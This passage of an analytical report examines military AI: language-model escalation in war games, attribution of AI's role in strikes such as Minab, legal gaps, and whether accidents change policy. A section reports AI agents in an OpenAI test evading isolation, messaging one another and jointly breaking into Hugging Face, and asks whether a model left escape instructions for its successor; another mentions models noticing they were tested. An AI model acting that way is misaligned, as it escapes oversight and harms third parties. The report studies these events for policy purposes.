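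The models were also poor at imitating groups. When they wrote out a discussion between team members, the members agreed far too easily, without the objections that are one of the safeguards in a real staff. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

### Why the results differ

The choice of model explains only part of the difference. Payne used Claude Sonnet 4 in both studies. In the framing experiment's English scenarios, all the models together chose to escalate only once, but Claude reached tactical nuclear use in 86% of its nuclear games. GPT-5.2 played in the games and also took the benchmark, where it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of escalation answers.

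| Study | Actions offered | What escalation earned | How often models chose the most extreme actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne's framing study | 3, none nuclear | Nothing extra on average | Once in over 700 decisions in English |
| Jensen and colleagues | 5, of which 2 nuclear | No score | Nuclear use under 2%, nuclear threats 8 to 22% |
| Payne's nuclear games | 30, of which 10 nuclear | Territory and victory | Tactical use or higher in at most 11% of a model's actions |

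A short list of options can make models look more extreme than they would if they could answer freely. Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers, usually proposing a mix of the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In the arms-control questions, they rejected both listed answers more than half the time and asked for cooperation with conditions.

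Rewards and deadlines probably explain most of the nuclear use in the games. In one deadline scenario, the models read that losing meant the end of their government and that "all options must be considered". Another included a call for "decisive nuclear action". Alarming sentences alone moved the benchmark rates by no more than 8 points, so the nuclear use seems to require more than wording. In the games, the models also faced an opponent that kept escalating, a running score and a last turn.

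The instructions described Beta's premier as unpredictable and dramatic, so a model that writes about using unpredictability as a weapon may simply be playing the part well. The language of the prompt also has an effect. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

The models may also have recognised that they were in a game. Claude Sonnet 4 once justified a threat to destroy cities by citing "the instruction" that the opportunity might not come again, which suggests it was reasoning from the game's rules. In a purely mathematical version of the framing study, OpenAI's o3 appeared to recognise the psychological theory under test. None of these studies tested whether a model behaves differently when it has reason to think a crisis is real, which could make it either more or less likely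 to escalate.

### Advice to a staff officer

Elbaum and Panter describe a realistic use of language models, in which a staff officer at US European Command gives a model data on Russian troop movements, asks for ways to deter an attack, and passes some of the suggestions to a commander. American forces already have language models in their targeting software, as the reports on Claude's role in Maven show.

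The instability would carry over to this setting. An officer who asks a model once has no sign that asking again might produce a different answer. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, the officer has a 60% chance of not seeing that option and a 40% chance of seeing it presented as the model's considered advice. Asking several times, with the options in a different order, would take little effort and would expose the disagreement.

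The effect of wording would carry over too. An officer who writes that the strait will be lost by 6 p.m. has added a deadline, and one who asks only for "deterrent options" has excluded concessions. The obvious remedy is to ask for ways to de-escalate as well, and Elbaum and Panter's results suggest this would help.

Rates of nuclear use in the games would not carry over to a model that advises an officer, because that model has no territory to win and cannot fire anything. Nor would results from the experiments that Fujimoto and Benz cite, in which models carried out simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, because those experiments tested models with the power to act. Advice does harm in another way, by making an extreme step look like a normal option. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which offer nuclear threats so readily could have this effect.

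The most important gap in the evidence is whether advice from a model changes what officers decide. The automation-bias experiments described earlier asked people to identify aircraft, a much simpler judgement than how to answer a blockade. Schneider's games suggest that inexperienced players with no good options would be the most likely to seize on confident advice. A direct test would give teams of officers the same crisis, with and without a model, and compare their decisions. If 10% of teams chose to strike without a model and 20% did so with one, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to detect the difference reliably. At five people per team, that is 2,000 players, more than three times as many as in Schneider's whole series.

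Other gaps would be easier to fill. People could play Payne's game under his rules, which would show how much of the nuclear use came from the models and how much from the scoring. Researchers could also add or remove a deadline while keeping the rest of the story the same. Outsiders would find it harder to test the systems that armed forces use, because those systems have their own instructions, documents and tools, and may behave differently from the public models. Turn-based games also give a model as long as it needs for each move, so they provide no evidence about two automated defences that react to each other within seconds.

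## How far AI's role can be established in each case

Kenneth Payne's program recorded every move in his simulated crises, so a critic could check which escalations were accidents. Nobody outside the armed forces has such a record of a real strike. The table applies the three tests set out at the start (whether AI was present, whether it contributed and whether it was decisive) to incidents already described and to two more, in Libya and Kuwait.

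| Case | Deaths | AI's role | Who holds the records | What the operator has admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | 3 airmen | Hand-written rules, so AI only on a broad definition; the software contributed and was probably decisive for the Tornado | US Army; Britain published a summary of its inquiry | Both shootdowns |
| Barisha, 2019 | 2 men | Present and contributed, according to one book; possibly decisive | US Central Command | The attack, but no harm to civilians |
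| Libya, 2020 | None publicly attributed to the drone | Drone probably present; no proof that it attacked by itself | Presumably Libyan and Turkish forces | Nothing; Turkish officials deny autonomous attacks |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Unknown number killed through wrong identifications | Present; contributed, according to unnamed officers, and decisive for some victims if they are right | Israeli military | Using Lavender as a database, but not to identify militants |
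| Minab, 2026 | About 156 | Probably present and contributed; probably not decisive | Pentagon | That its inquiry linked the strike to an American missile |
| Kuwait, 2026 | None | No public evidence of any | Kuwaiti and American forces | Friendly fire, without a published cause |
| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 2026 | 3 civilians | Present and contributed, according to Ukrainian officers; unclear whether decisive | Russian forces; Ukraine has some wreckage | No known statement about the software |

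No force involved in these cases has publicly confirmed that software trained on data contributed to the harm. The firmest finding concerns Patriot, partly because two of the dead were British, so Britain held its own board of inquiry and could question an ally. The *Gettysburg* investigation, which examined how the US Navy shot down its own aircraft, is similarly detailed. A United Nations mission investigated Minab, but the US government never answered its letters.

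### Why the evidence is hard to get

Armed forces have a fair reason to classify the logs of their targeting systems, which could reveal what the sensors can see, which informants supplied reports and how high a score a detection needs before staff look at it. An enemy who knew that score would know how good a disguise has to be. But classification also hides mistakes, and the people who decide what to release may be the ones whose decisions the logs would expose. Sometimes nobody recorded whether a strike used AI, so there is no record to release.

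Weapons also destroy evidence of how they worked. A drone's computer usually blows up with its warhead, so Ukrainian investigators had to draw conclusions about the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia from two others that survived. Even with good wreckage, investigators can answer only some questions. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, Dutch investigators identified it as a Buk from fragments and damage, but they could not tell from the fragments what the missile crew had seen on their screens. Decision-support software leaves no trace at the site of a strike.

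Learned models are harder to investigate because they have no written criteria like Patriot's to read. To find out why a model labelled a bus as a launcher, an engineer has to rerun the image with parts of it covered and see how the score changes. This works only if somebody kept the image, the exact version of the model and its settings. Some tools draw a heat map of the parts of an image that mattered most, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that some popular ones drew much the same map after researchers scrambled the model's learned values. Asking a language model afterwards why it ranked a site highly only produces new text, not a record of the earlier calculation.

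Suppliers may have information that investigators need, and contracts determine who can see it. Investigators also need the contract to tell a fault from a misunderstanding, since staff may expect a check that the supplier never agreed to provide. One system can contain several companies' products, as Maven contained Anthropic's Claude. Some suppliers know little about how their software is used. Microsoft, whose products the Israeli military used, said in May 2025 that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

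In civilian cases, lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents, but suits over deaths in war rarely get that far. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had worked on the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars such claims when they arise from combat.

When records are missing, blame tends to fall on the person nearest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where a light on the control panel showed that a valve had been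 signaled to close, not that it had actually closed. The officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 may be another example, if Hawley is right that the officer meant only to prepare the launchers.

Commanders can also blame the AI, which draws attention away from whoever chose the software, set the deadline or cut the staff who checked targets. Suppliers gain from blaming operators, and critics of military AI have reasons to suspect the software before the evidence is available.

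### Libya, 2020

A few sentences in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country, made headlines around the world. They concern a 2020 offensive by the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. According to the panel, these weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

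The panel's wording does not establish that a drone attacked anyone by itself. The word "or" leaves open which weapon made any particular attack, and "programmed" describes what the drones could do without a radio link, not whether they lacked one when they struck. The panel described no specific Kargu-2 attack and attributed no death to the drone. Its phrase "significant casualties" probably refers to losses of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, because it directly follows a reference to them and the sentence goes on to describe how they operated. An article in The Verge took the phrase to mean casualties among Haftar's forces.

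The panel's evidence is thin too. For the Kargu-2, the passage cites an annex that contains only an infographic about the weapon. In its list of embargo violations, the panel calls the drone a loitering munition and says it identified the drone on 27 May 2020, two months after the government announced the offensive.

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died, but that the UN experts implied they probably had. Turkish officials rejected the story. Özgür Güleryüz, chief executive of the manufacturer STM, said an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, said the Turkish armed forces' procedure for giving the final order ruled out such attacks, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*.

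These denials are weak evidence of how the drone was used in Libya. STM knows what the drone can do, but may not know how a unit there set it. Demir was describing Turkish procedure, which Libyan forces may not have followed in the offensive the panel described, even with Turkish advisers. STM had also advertised the drone's onboard machine learning as a way to attack vehicles and people, although this doesn't rule out an operator confirming each target.

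Independent specialists also disagreed. In a Verge article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the researcher Zachary Kallenborn said the panel "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, replied that the drone could operate that way, but "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to assign any death to one weapon. Several weapons may hit the same retreating column, and nobody examines the bodies afterwards. Kallenborn pointed out a more lasting problem, that a Kargu-2 attacking by itself looks exactly like one a person is flying.

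Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that commanders are responsible for every weapon they use, supervised or not. He thinks the debate about a first killing by an autonomous robot misses the point, which is whether commanders kept the drone away from civilians and whether it could recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers. He is right that a commander's responsibility doesn't depend on proof of AI's role. But an investigator checking whether commanders took those precautions would need the drone's settings, which are also the missing evidence about whether it acted autonomously.

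### Kuwait, March 2026

Shortly after 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six airmen ejected safely. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that it was investigating the cause.

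Air defences can include fighter aircraft, but many commentators thought of ground-based missile batteries. The Pentagon and Anthropic were also publicly quarrelling about autonomous weapons at the time. flyingpenguin's blog post *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire* (2026) blamed an automated system that no human had stopped. The blogger asked only near the end whether the weapon had been a Patriot and whether it had been in automatic mode.

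The Wall Street Journal gave a different account on 3 March. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), an unnamed American official said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets. A second official said this happened soon after Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a similar account from its own sources. Two days later, New Lines mentioned the Journal's story but still wrote that the general consensus pointed to a Patriot.

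Video then strengthened the case that the F/A-18 shot down the F-15Es. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes footage, probably genuine but unconfirmed, that shows the F/A-18 and a burning F-15E close together. The small explosion in earlier footage suggested a short-range, heat-seeking missile. The Aviationist notes that the F-15E has no sensor to warn of such missiles, which would explain why one of the jets flew straight and level until the missile exploded.

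Nobody has publicly explained why the pilot fired three times. Both types of aircraft carry identification equipment, and Western air forces normally require a pilot to identify an unknown aircraft by eye before firing. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ he could imagine one accidental launch but not three. He suggested that ground controllers might have directed the pilot to the jets, and that the pilot then saw what he expected to see, though he found even this barely plausible. TWZ also raises the possibility of a deliberate attack but calls it hard to believe. In 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after their pilots misidentified them by eye, killing 26 people.

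In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data list all three F-15E losses as friendly fire. No official account of the cause appears to be public.

On present evidence, a person chose the targets and there is no sign that AI was involved. An investigation could still find that automation contributed, for instance if a false label on the controllers' display led them to send the pilot towards the American jets. The account that blames the pilot comes from unnamed officials, and Elish would expect him to be blamed because he was the person closest to the failure.

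The early guess about Patriot could have led to the wrong remedy, because requiring a human to approve every Patriot launch would not stop a pilot from pulling the trigger. Hasty claims also make it easier for armed forces to dismiss better-supported ones. Attribution has been too slow at least as often. For example, the account of Maven's part in the Barisha attack comes from a book published more than six years later.

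### Military exclusions in law and incident records

Civilian AI rules would produce some of the missing evidence if they applied to armed forces. Under the European Union's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems will have to build in automatic logging, keep the logs they control for at least six months and report serious incidents, including deaths, to the authorities. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU lawmakers reasoned that member states are responsible for national security and that international law is better suited to regulating military AI. International law requires states to investigate suspected war crimes, but no general rule requires them to log what their software recommended or to publish their findings.

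The EU AI Act's military exclusion depends on how people use a system. If an army gives its image-recognition software to a police force, the Act can apply to the police use. The Act can also cover a language model when a company sells it to the public, but not when the model is part of a system used only for targeting.

Other laws have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence. The 2025 California law mentioned earlier excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. Whether a strike like the one on Minab could count under that law would therefore depend partly on its legality, which the parties dispute.

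Incident databases include military AI, but they depend on journalists. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm linked to AI, includes a press report on the Kargu-2 that relays the UN panel's claims. The OECD's monitor separates incidents, in which harm happened, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. It lists *Experts Warn of AI's Escalating Risks in Military Decision-Making*, an entry about warnings at a security forum in Singapore, as a hazard because the press coverage described no actual harm. Software makes these classifications from news articles, so the monitor misses accidents that stay secret and can include events that were misreported. Comparing the number of military and civilian entries would partly measure how freely journalists can report on each.

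### Records, investigators and release

A fairly short record of each strike would answer most of the open questions.

| What the force would keep | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| The software, its version and its settings | Whether AI was present, and whether a drone was in autonomous mode |
| The input, the output and the score | Whether the software made a mistake or people misread a correct result |
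| What staff saw, what they did and how long they took | Whether the output contributed to the decision |
| When the target first entered a list, and from which source | Whether the force would have attacked it without AI |

Operators of a drone that explodes would have to save its settings on the ground before launch. In every case, a copy should go immediately to an office outside the chain of command, so that nobody involved can alter it.

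Investigators cannot tell from logs alone what staff would have done without AI. They could test this by giving 20 teams of officers the same files without the ranking program, and without telling them which target is wrong. If 15 teams approve a strike on the clinic, the old record was probably enough to cause the strike. If only one does, the strike probably would not have happened without the program.

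Investigators need access to secret material and independence from the commanders involved. The US Air Force's handling of aircraft crashes is a partial precedent. It holds a confidential safety investigation, so that crews can speak freely, and a separate accident investigation, whose report it normally publishes. For AI, the accident investigation would need engineers who can rerun the model and the authority to obtain the supplier's contract and test results.

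A deadline for publishing findings should run from the date of the strike, whereas the House's proposal on Minab counts from the report's completion. With a fixed limit of, say, 180 days, investigators would publish what they knew by then and mark what remained unsettled. Armed forces could reasonably object that publishing full logs would help an enemy, but investigators and legislators with security clearance could examine the logs while the public received only a finding on each of the three tests. Confirming whether Maven detected the van at Barisha, for example, would tell an enemy very little. None of this would work with a government that refuses to take part, so investigators of Russian drone strikes will still have to rely mainly on wreckage.

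## Whether a military AI accident would change AI policy

Some people who fear advanced AI hope that an early disaster, which they call a warning shot, would persuade governments to act against a greater danger. The strike on the school in Minab is the closest thing to a test of this, because it killed more than 150 people and officials have linked it to reliance on targeting software. It has led to letters, hearings and draft rules, but by mid-November 2026 Congress had not finished the defence bill that contains most of those rules.

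### What a warning shot needs

Supporters of a halt to work on superintelligent AI have listed eight conditions for a warning shot that leads to effective action:

1. The event is likely enough to happen at all.
2. It comes while there is still time to prevent the greater danger.
3. It is shocking enough to make a lasting impression.
4. It happens suddenly, because people get used to gradual change.
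5. It is unexpected, so people cannot dismiss it as something they already knew about.
6. People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
7. It turns them against further AI development, instead of making them want more AI for protection.
8. Advocates have a workable policy ready.

The people who drew up this list doubt that military AI would meet its criteria. Much of the technology is secret, and armed forces have introduced it gradually. Footage of an armed robot confronting a person would be shocking, but viewers might blame the robot's manufacturer or the police force using it rather than the companies that build the most advanced AI. The public may also like military robots. Ukraine's General Staff credits them with reducing casualties by up to 30%, and voters elsewhere could want the same for their own soldiers.

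These doubts mostly concern displays of military power, such as a drone that beats the best human pilots. An accident does obvious harm, so it is more likely to cause a backlash. The list also uses a demanding standard, since "effective action" means restraining the development of superintelligence. After an accident, a government could change AI policy by tightening its rules on targeting, without slowing any AI company.

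### Whether disasters move governments

The case for expecting a response is that governments act more readily on failures than on predictions. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that pauses, limits on deployment and compulsory oversight may become possible to discuss only after a concrete incident. Advocates would then be asking for a response to an actual event rather than a scenario.

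Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to superintelligence research, are much less hopeful. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, argues that a superintelligent system would leave nobody in a position to learn from the disaster. Any clear warning would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could reply that the remedy is smarter AI. Commentators made a similar argument after Minab, saying that more AI would have saved the school.

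The website also says that the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although nobody had ruled out a laboratory leak. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led the United States to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people must prepare a response before the disaster comes.

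The Iraq example supports part of the opposing view, since it shows that a shock can greatly change a government's policy. But it also shows that the new policy may have little to do with what caused the shock. After a military AI accident, armed forces and their suppliers would also have plans ready, which might involve buying better software.

Near misses are even less likely to change minds. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* notes that people can take the Cold War's false alarms as evidence that nuclear deterrence is safe, because no war followed. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now get their information from such different sources that they may not agree on what happened.

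### How Congress and the Pentagon responded to Minab

Minab met several of the conditions. Missiles killed more than 120 children in one morning, and legislators drafted rules within months. The strike was less clearly unexpected, because American forces had hit the wrong buildings before they used AI for targeting. In 1999, for example, they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after relying on databases that lacked its current address.

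Minab fell furthest short on the condition that the accident be attributed to AI. President Trump at first blamed Iran without evidence, and in March former officials told reporters that people were at fault. Months later, officials said that staff had relied too much on Maven. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which reviewed Congress's proposals in the summer, still described the strike as not publicly attributed to an AI error.

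Some members of Congress immediately asked about AI. On 12 March, Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it, according to Common Dreams. More than 120 members signed the letter, according to NBC News's *Democrats ask Pentagon about Iran school strike and role of AI* (2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, told reporters that he did not know enough to say whether a person always approved strikes, and added, "I'm not looking for detail like that" (NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*).

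Later discussions often mixed the strike with other worries. At an April meeting described in AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), one congresswoman raised the use of AI in the Iran war, and a congressman feared that AI might stop American forces from killing because it judged an action immoral. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

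In October the Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked the White House about President Trump's use of chatbots. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that their letter cited the Minab school strike as an example of AI misuse. The letter also cited a near miss in which the military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship, which the two Democrats said could have started a war with China. The letter shows that some legislators blame AI for the Minab strike, but it is not evidence that AI was to blame.

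There appears to be no published poll on whether Minab changed Americans' views of military AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from the November elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That question was broad enough to include concerns about electricity bills and jobs as well as war.

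Spending has grown, contrary to what a backlash would produce. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them (MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). Dozens of defence companies that focus on AI spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, up more than 60% in a year (Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*). Under the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine, approved after the strike, AI is expected to have a larger role.

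The midterm elections may change this, because Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicts that they will scrutinise the Pentagon closely. They will be able to subpoena the unreleased Minab report, which would help more with attribution than another letter.

### Rules for AI and protections for civilians

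Some of the proposed measures concern AI, and others would protect civilians whatever tools staff used. The error at Minab began with an old database entry, so a rule about AI could work as written and still leave the school on the list.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Just Security describes the AI provisions in both. The Senate committee's version would require that commanders and operators can supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force and understand the situation in which they use the system. It would also require training staff to question and override the software, and create a repository of failures. The House version would make the Pentagon extend its autonomous weapons directive to software that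 recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, which the current directive does not cover.

A separate bipartisan bill, introduced in July, would require commanders, for five years after it becomes law, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI (Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026)). This check might not have caught the error at Minab, although it seems suited to such cases. The military intelligence database did not use AI, and an officer who checked Maven's recommendation against it would have found the same wrong label.

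| Measure | Aimed at | Status in November 2026 | Would it have caught the error at Minab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven functions that re-examine old intelligence | AI | In use | Possibly, if they compared the entry with recent images |
| Senate rules on human control and training | AI | In an unfinished defence bill | Perhaps, if training had led staff to doubt the list |
| House extension of the directive to targeting software | AI | In an unfinished defence bill | Depends on what the Pentagon wrote; better records would help investigators |
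| Check against a source without AI | AI | Separate bill | Probably not |
| A civilian-harm office required by law | Civilian harm | Separate Senate bill | Perhaps, if planners had consulted it |
| Deadline for giving the House committee the Minab report | Civilian harm | In the House's version of the defence bill | No, but it could help prevent a repeat |

The Senate's failure repository might not include Minab, since Palantir says its software worked as it should. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills systematically requires staff to assess an AI system's risk to civilians before using it, and none covers reviews after strikes to which AI contributed. The bills also don't limit the pace of AI-assisted campaigns, although staff need time to check targets carefully.

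These proposals also can't be credited to Minab alone. Senators introduced most of their bills in May and June, after the strike but also after Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon and reports that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. At a Senate hearing, Mark Kelly asked officials about AI targeting in Iran and objected to the treatment of Anthropic, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*.

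An analyst told Small Wars Journal (2026) that legislation would be harder to undo than a Pentagon directive, which officials can reinterpret or quietly revise without asking Congress. But the aftermath of an earlier strike shows that a law is only a partial safeguard.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone crew followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours and destroyed it, believing it carried a bomb. The missile killed ten civilians, including seven children and the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The Pentagon defended the strike until The New York Times investigated it, then admitted the mistake on 17 September. According to public accounts, the cause was people misreading what they saw, not AI.

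The strike and the newspaper's later investigation of the Pentagon's own files on civilian deaths led to an August 2022 plan for specialist staff and a centre to advise commanders on protecting civilians. Congress wrote the centre into law that December, but Hegseth still cut its staff later. Oliverio reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the civilian-protection system had lost staff and funding. The policies still exist on paper, according to Just Security.

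The Kabul accident therefore supports both sides of the argument about warning shots. It killed ten foreigners and did change American policy within a year, even though it did not meet the condition about AI. But the change did not survive a new administration, and nobody on the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills, but nobody was killed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

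OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). House Democrats sent the company 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026). Pergram's *Congress meets AI as fears of human extinction jolt Capitol Hill* (2026) said members were in "freakout mode" in September. In December, House Democrats were still planning investigations and new rules because of AI hacks during testing, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (CyberScoop, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026).

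| | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | About 156 | None |
| Who was responsible | The Pentagon, which admitted it within three weeks | The US, according to a UN mission; Washington has not accepted responsibility | OpenAI, which identified its agents about a week after the attack |
| AI's role | None known | Probable but disputed | Agents carried out the attack |
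| Public findings | A summary of the inquiry and, later, drone video | No Pentagon report by 26 November | Reports by OpenAI and outside researchers within about six weeks |
| Main change so far | New civilian-protection staff, later cut | New checks in Maven; draft rules | A pause in some training; plans for regulation |

Published records explain part of the difference. Outsiders who had studied the agents' messages could say what the agents did, so the debate moved quickly to how to respond, while the debate over Minab is still about what happened.

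It also mattered that one named developer ran the agents and could stop training them without asking anyone. Maven combines products from several companies, and the armed forces decide how to use it. A supplier that wanted to suspend the system would be dealing with a customer at war. A company also loses much less by pausing a training run for two weeks than an army would by giving up targeting software in the middle of a campaign.

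The AI's conduct was also easy to see in the Hugging Face attack. No officer approved it, so there was no one in between to blame for the harm. The attack also resembled what many people fear most, AI systems acting together against their developers' wishes. By contrast, a stale label on a target list looks like an ordinary military mistake, even if software made it more dangerous.

Three events are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, and other differences may have mattered too. A different administration was in office in 2021, and the victims at Hugging Face were an American company and its users, not children in a country the United States was bombing. The Kabul case suggests that reform is possible even when the victims are foreign, if the government admits what it did.

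A military accident could have the features that Minab lacked. If an autonomous weapon killed troops on its own side without a person approving the shot, the military would have to explain their deaths and would have a strong reason to find the cause. Friendly fire has already changed practice, as the later corrections to Patriot and Aegis show. But those corrections applied to particular weapons, and nobody proposed slowing AI development because of the incidents.

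### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also try to limit military AI on its own. Anthropic tried this before the Minab strike, and the outcome affects what suppliers are likely to do after the next accident. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 3 March 2026, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to keep its products out of defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts.

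On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the first law. She found that the designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.

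The California case depended on a law about sabotage by an adversary, but the appeals court held that the second law does not require bad intent. The dissenting judge thought it did. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied on two incidents: the model had declined some researchers' queries at a government agency, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. The majority also found that the order resulted from Anthropic refusing a contract term, not from its public advocacy (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)).

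The Pentagon has since said it has stopped using Anthropic's products. By 13 November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling, and the California injunction was still in force.

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because a commander cannot rely on a tool that may stop working for reasons the supplier decides. But the legal argument was about software that may not work when needed, and Minab raised the opposite problem, that staff accept software's output too easily. Anthropic's objection also did not keep AI out of targeting. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI, and a Pentagon official said in a sworn statement that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven during the Iran war, in which American forces hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. A supplier that sets limits after an accident could likewise lose its contract to a competitor that does not.

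### The treaty talks in Geneva

States that wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons had hoped to agree to start negotiations in November 2026, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. The treaty restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and 128 countries have ratified it. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed the negotiations.

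The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to that. It gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker text, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

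The convention's parties decide by consensus, so one state can block what nearly all the others want. A disaster would have to change the minds of the countries with the most advanced weapons, and neither the deaths at Minab nor the reported attacks by Russian drones did so. Even the treaty the ICRC wants would not have covered Minab, because it concerns weapons that select their own targets, not software that proposes targets to people.

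The seven countries and their supporters could negotiate elsewhere. In 1996 the parties to the same convention agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, and a large group of states signed a separate treaty banning them the next year. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could come sooner after a shocking accident, but it might not bind the militaries most likely to cause one.
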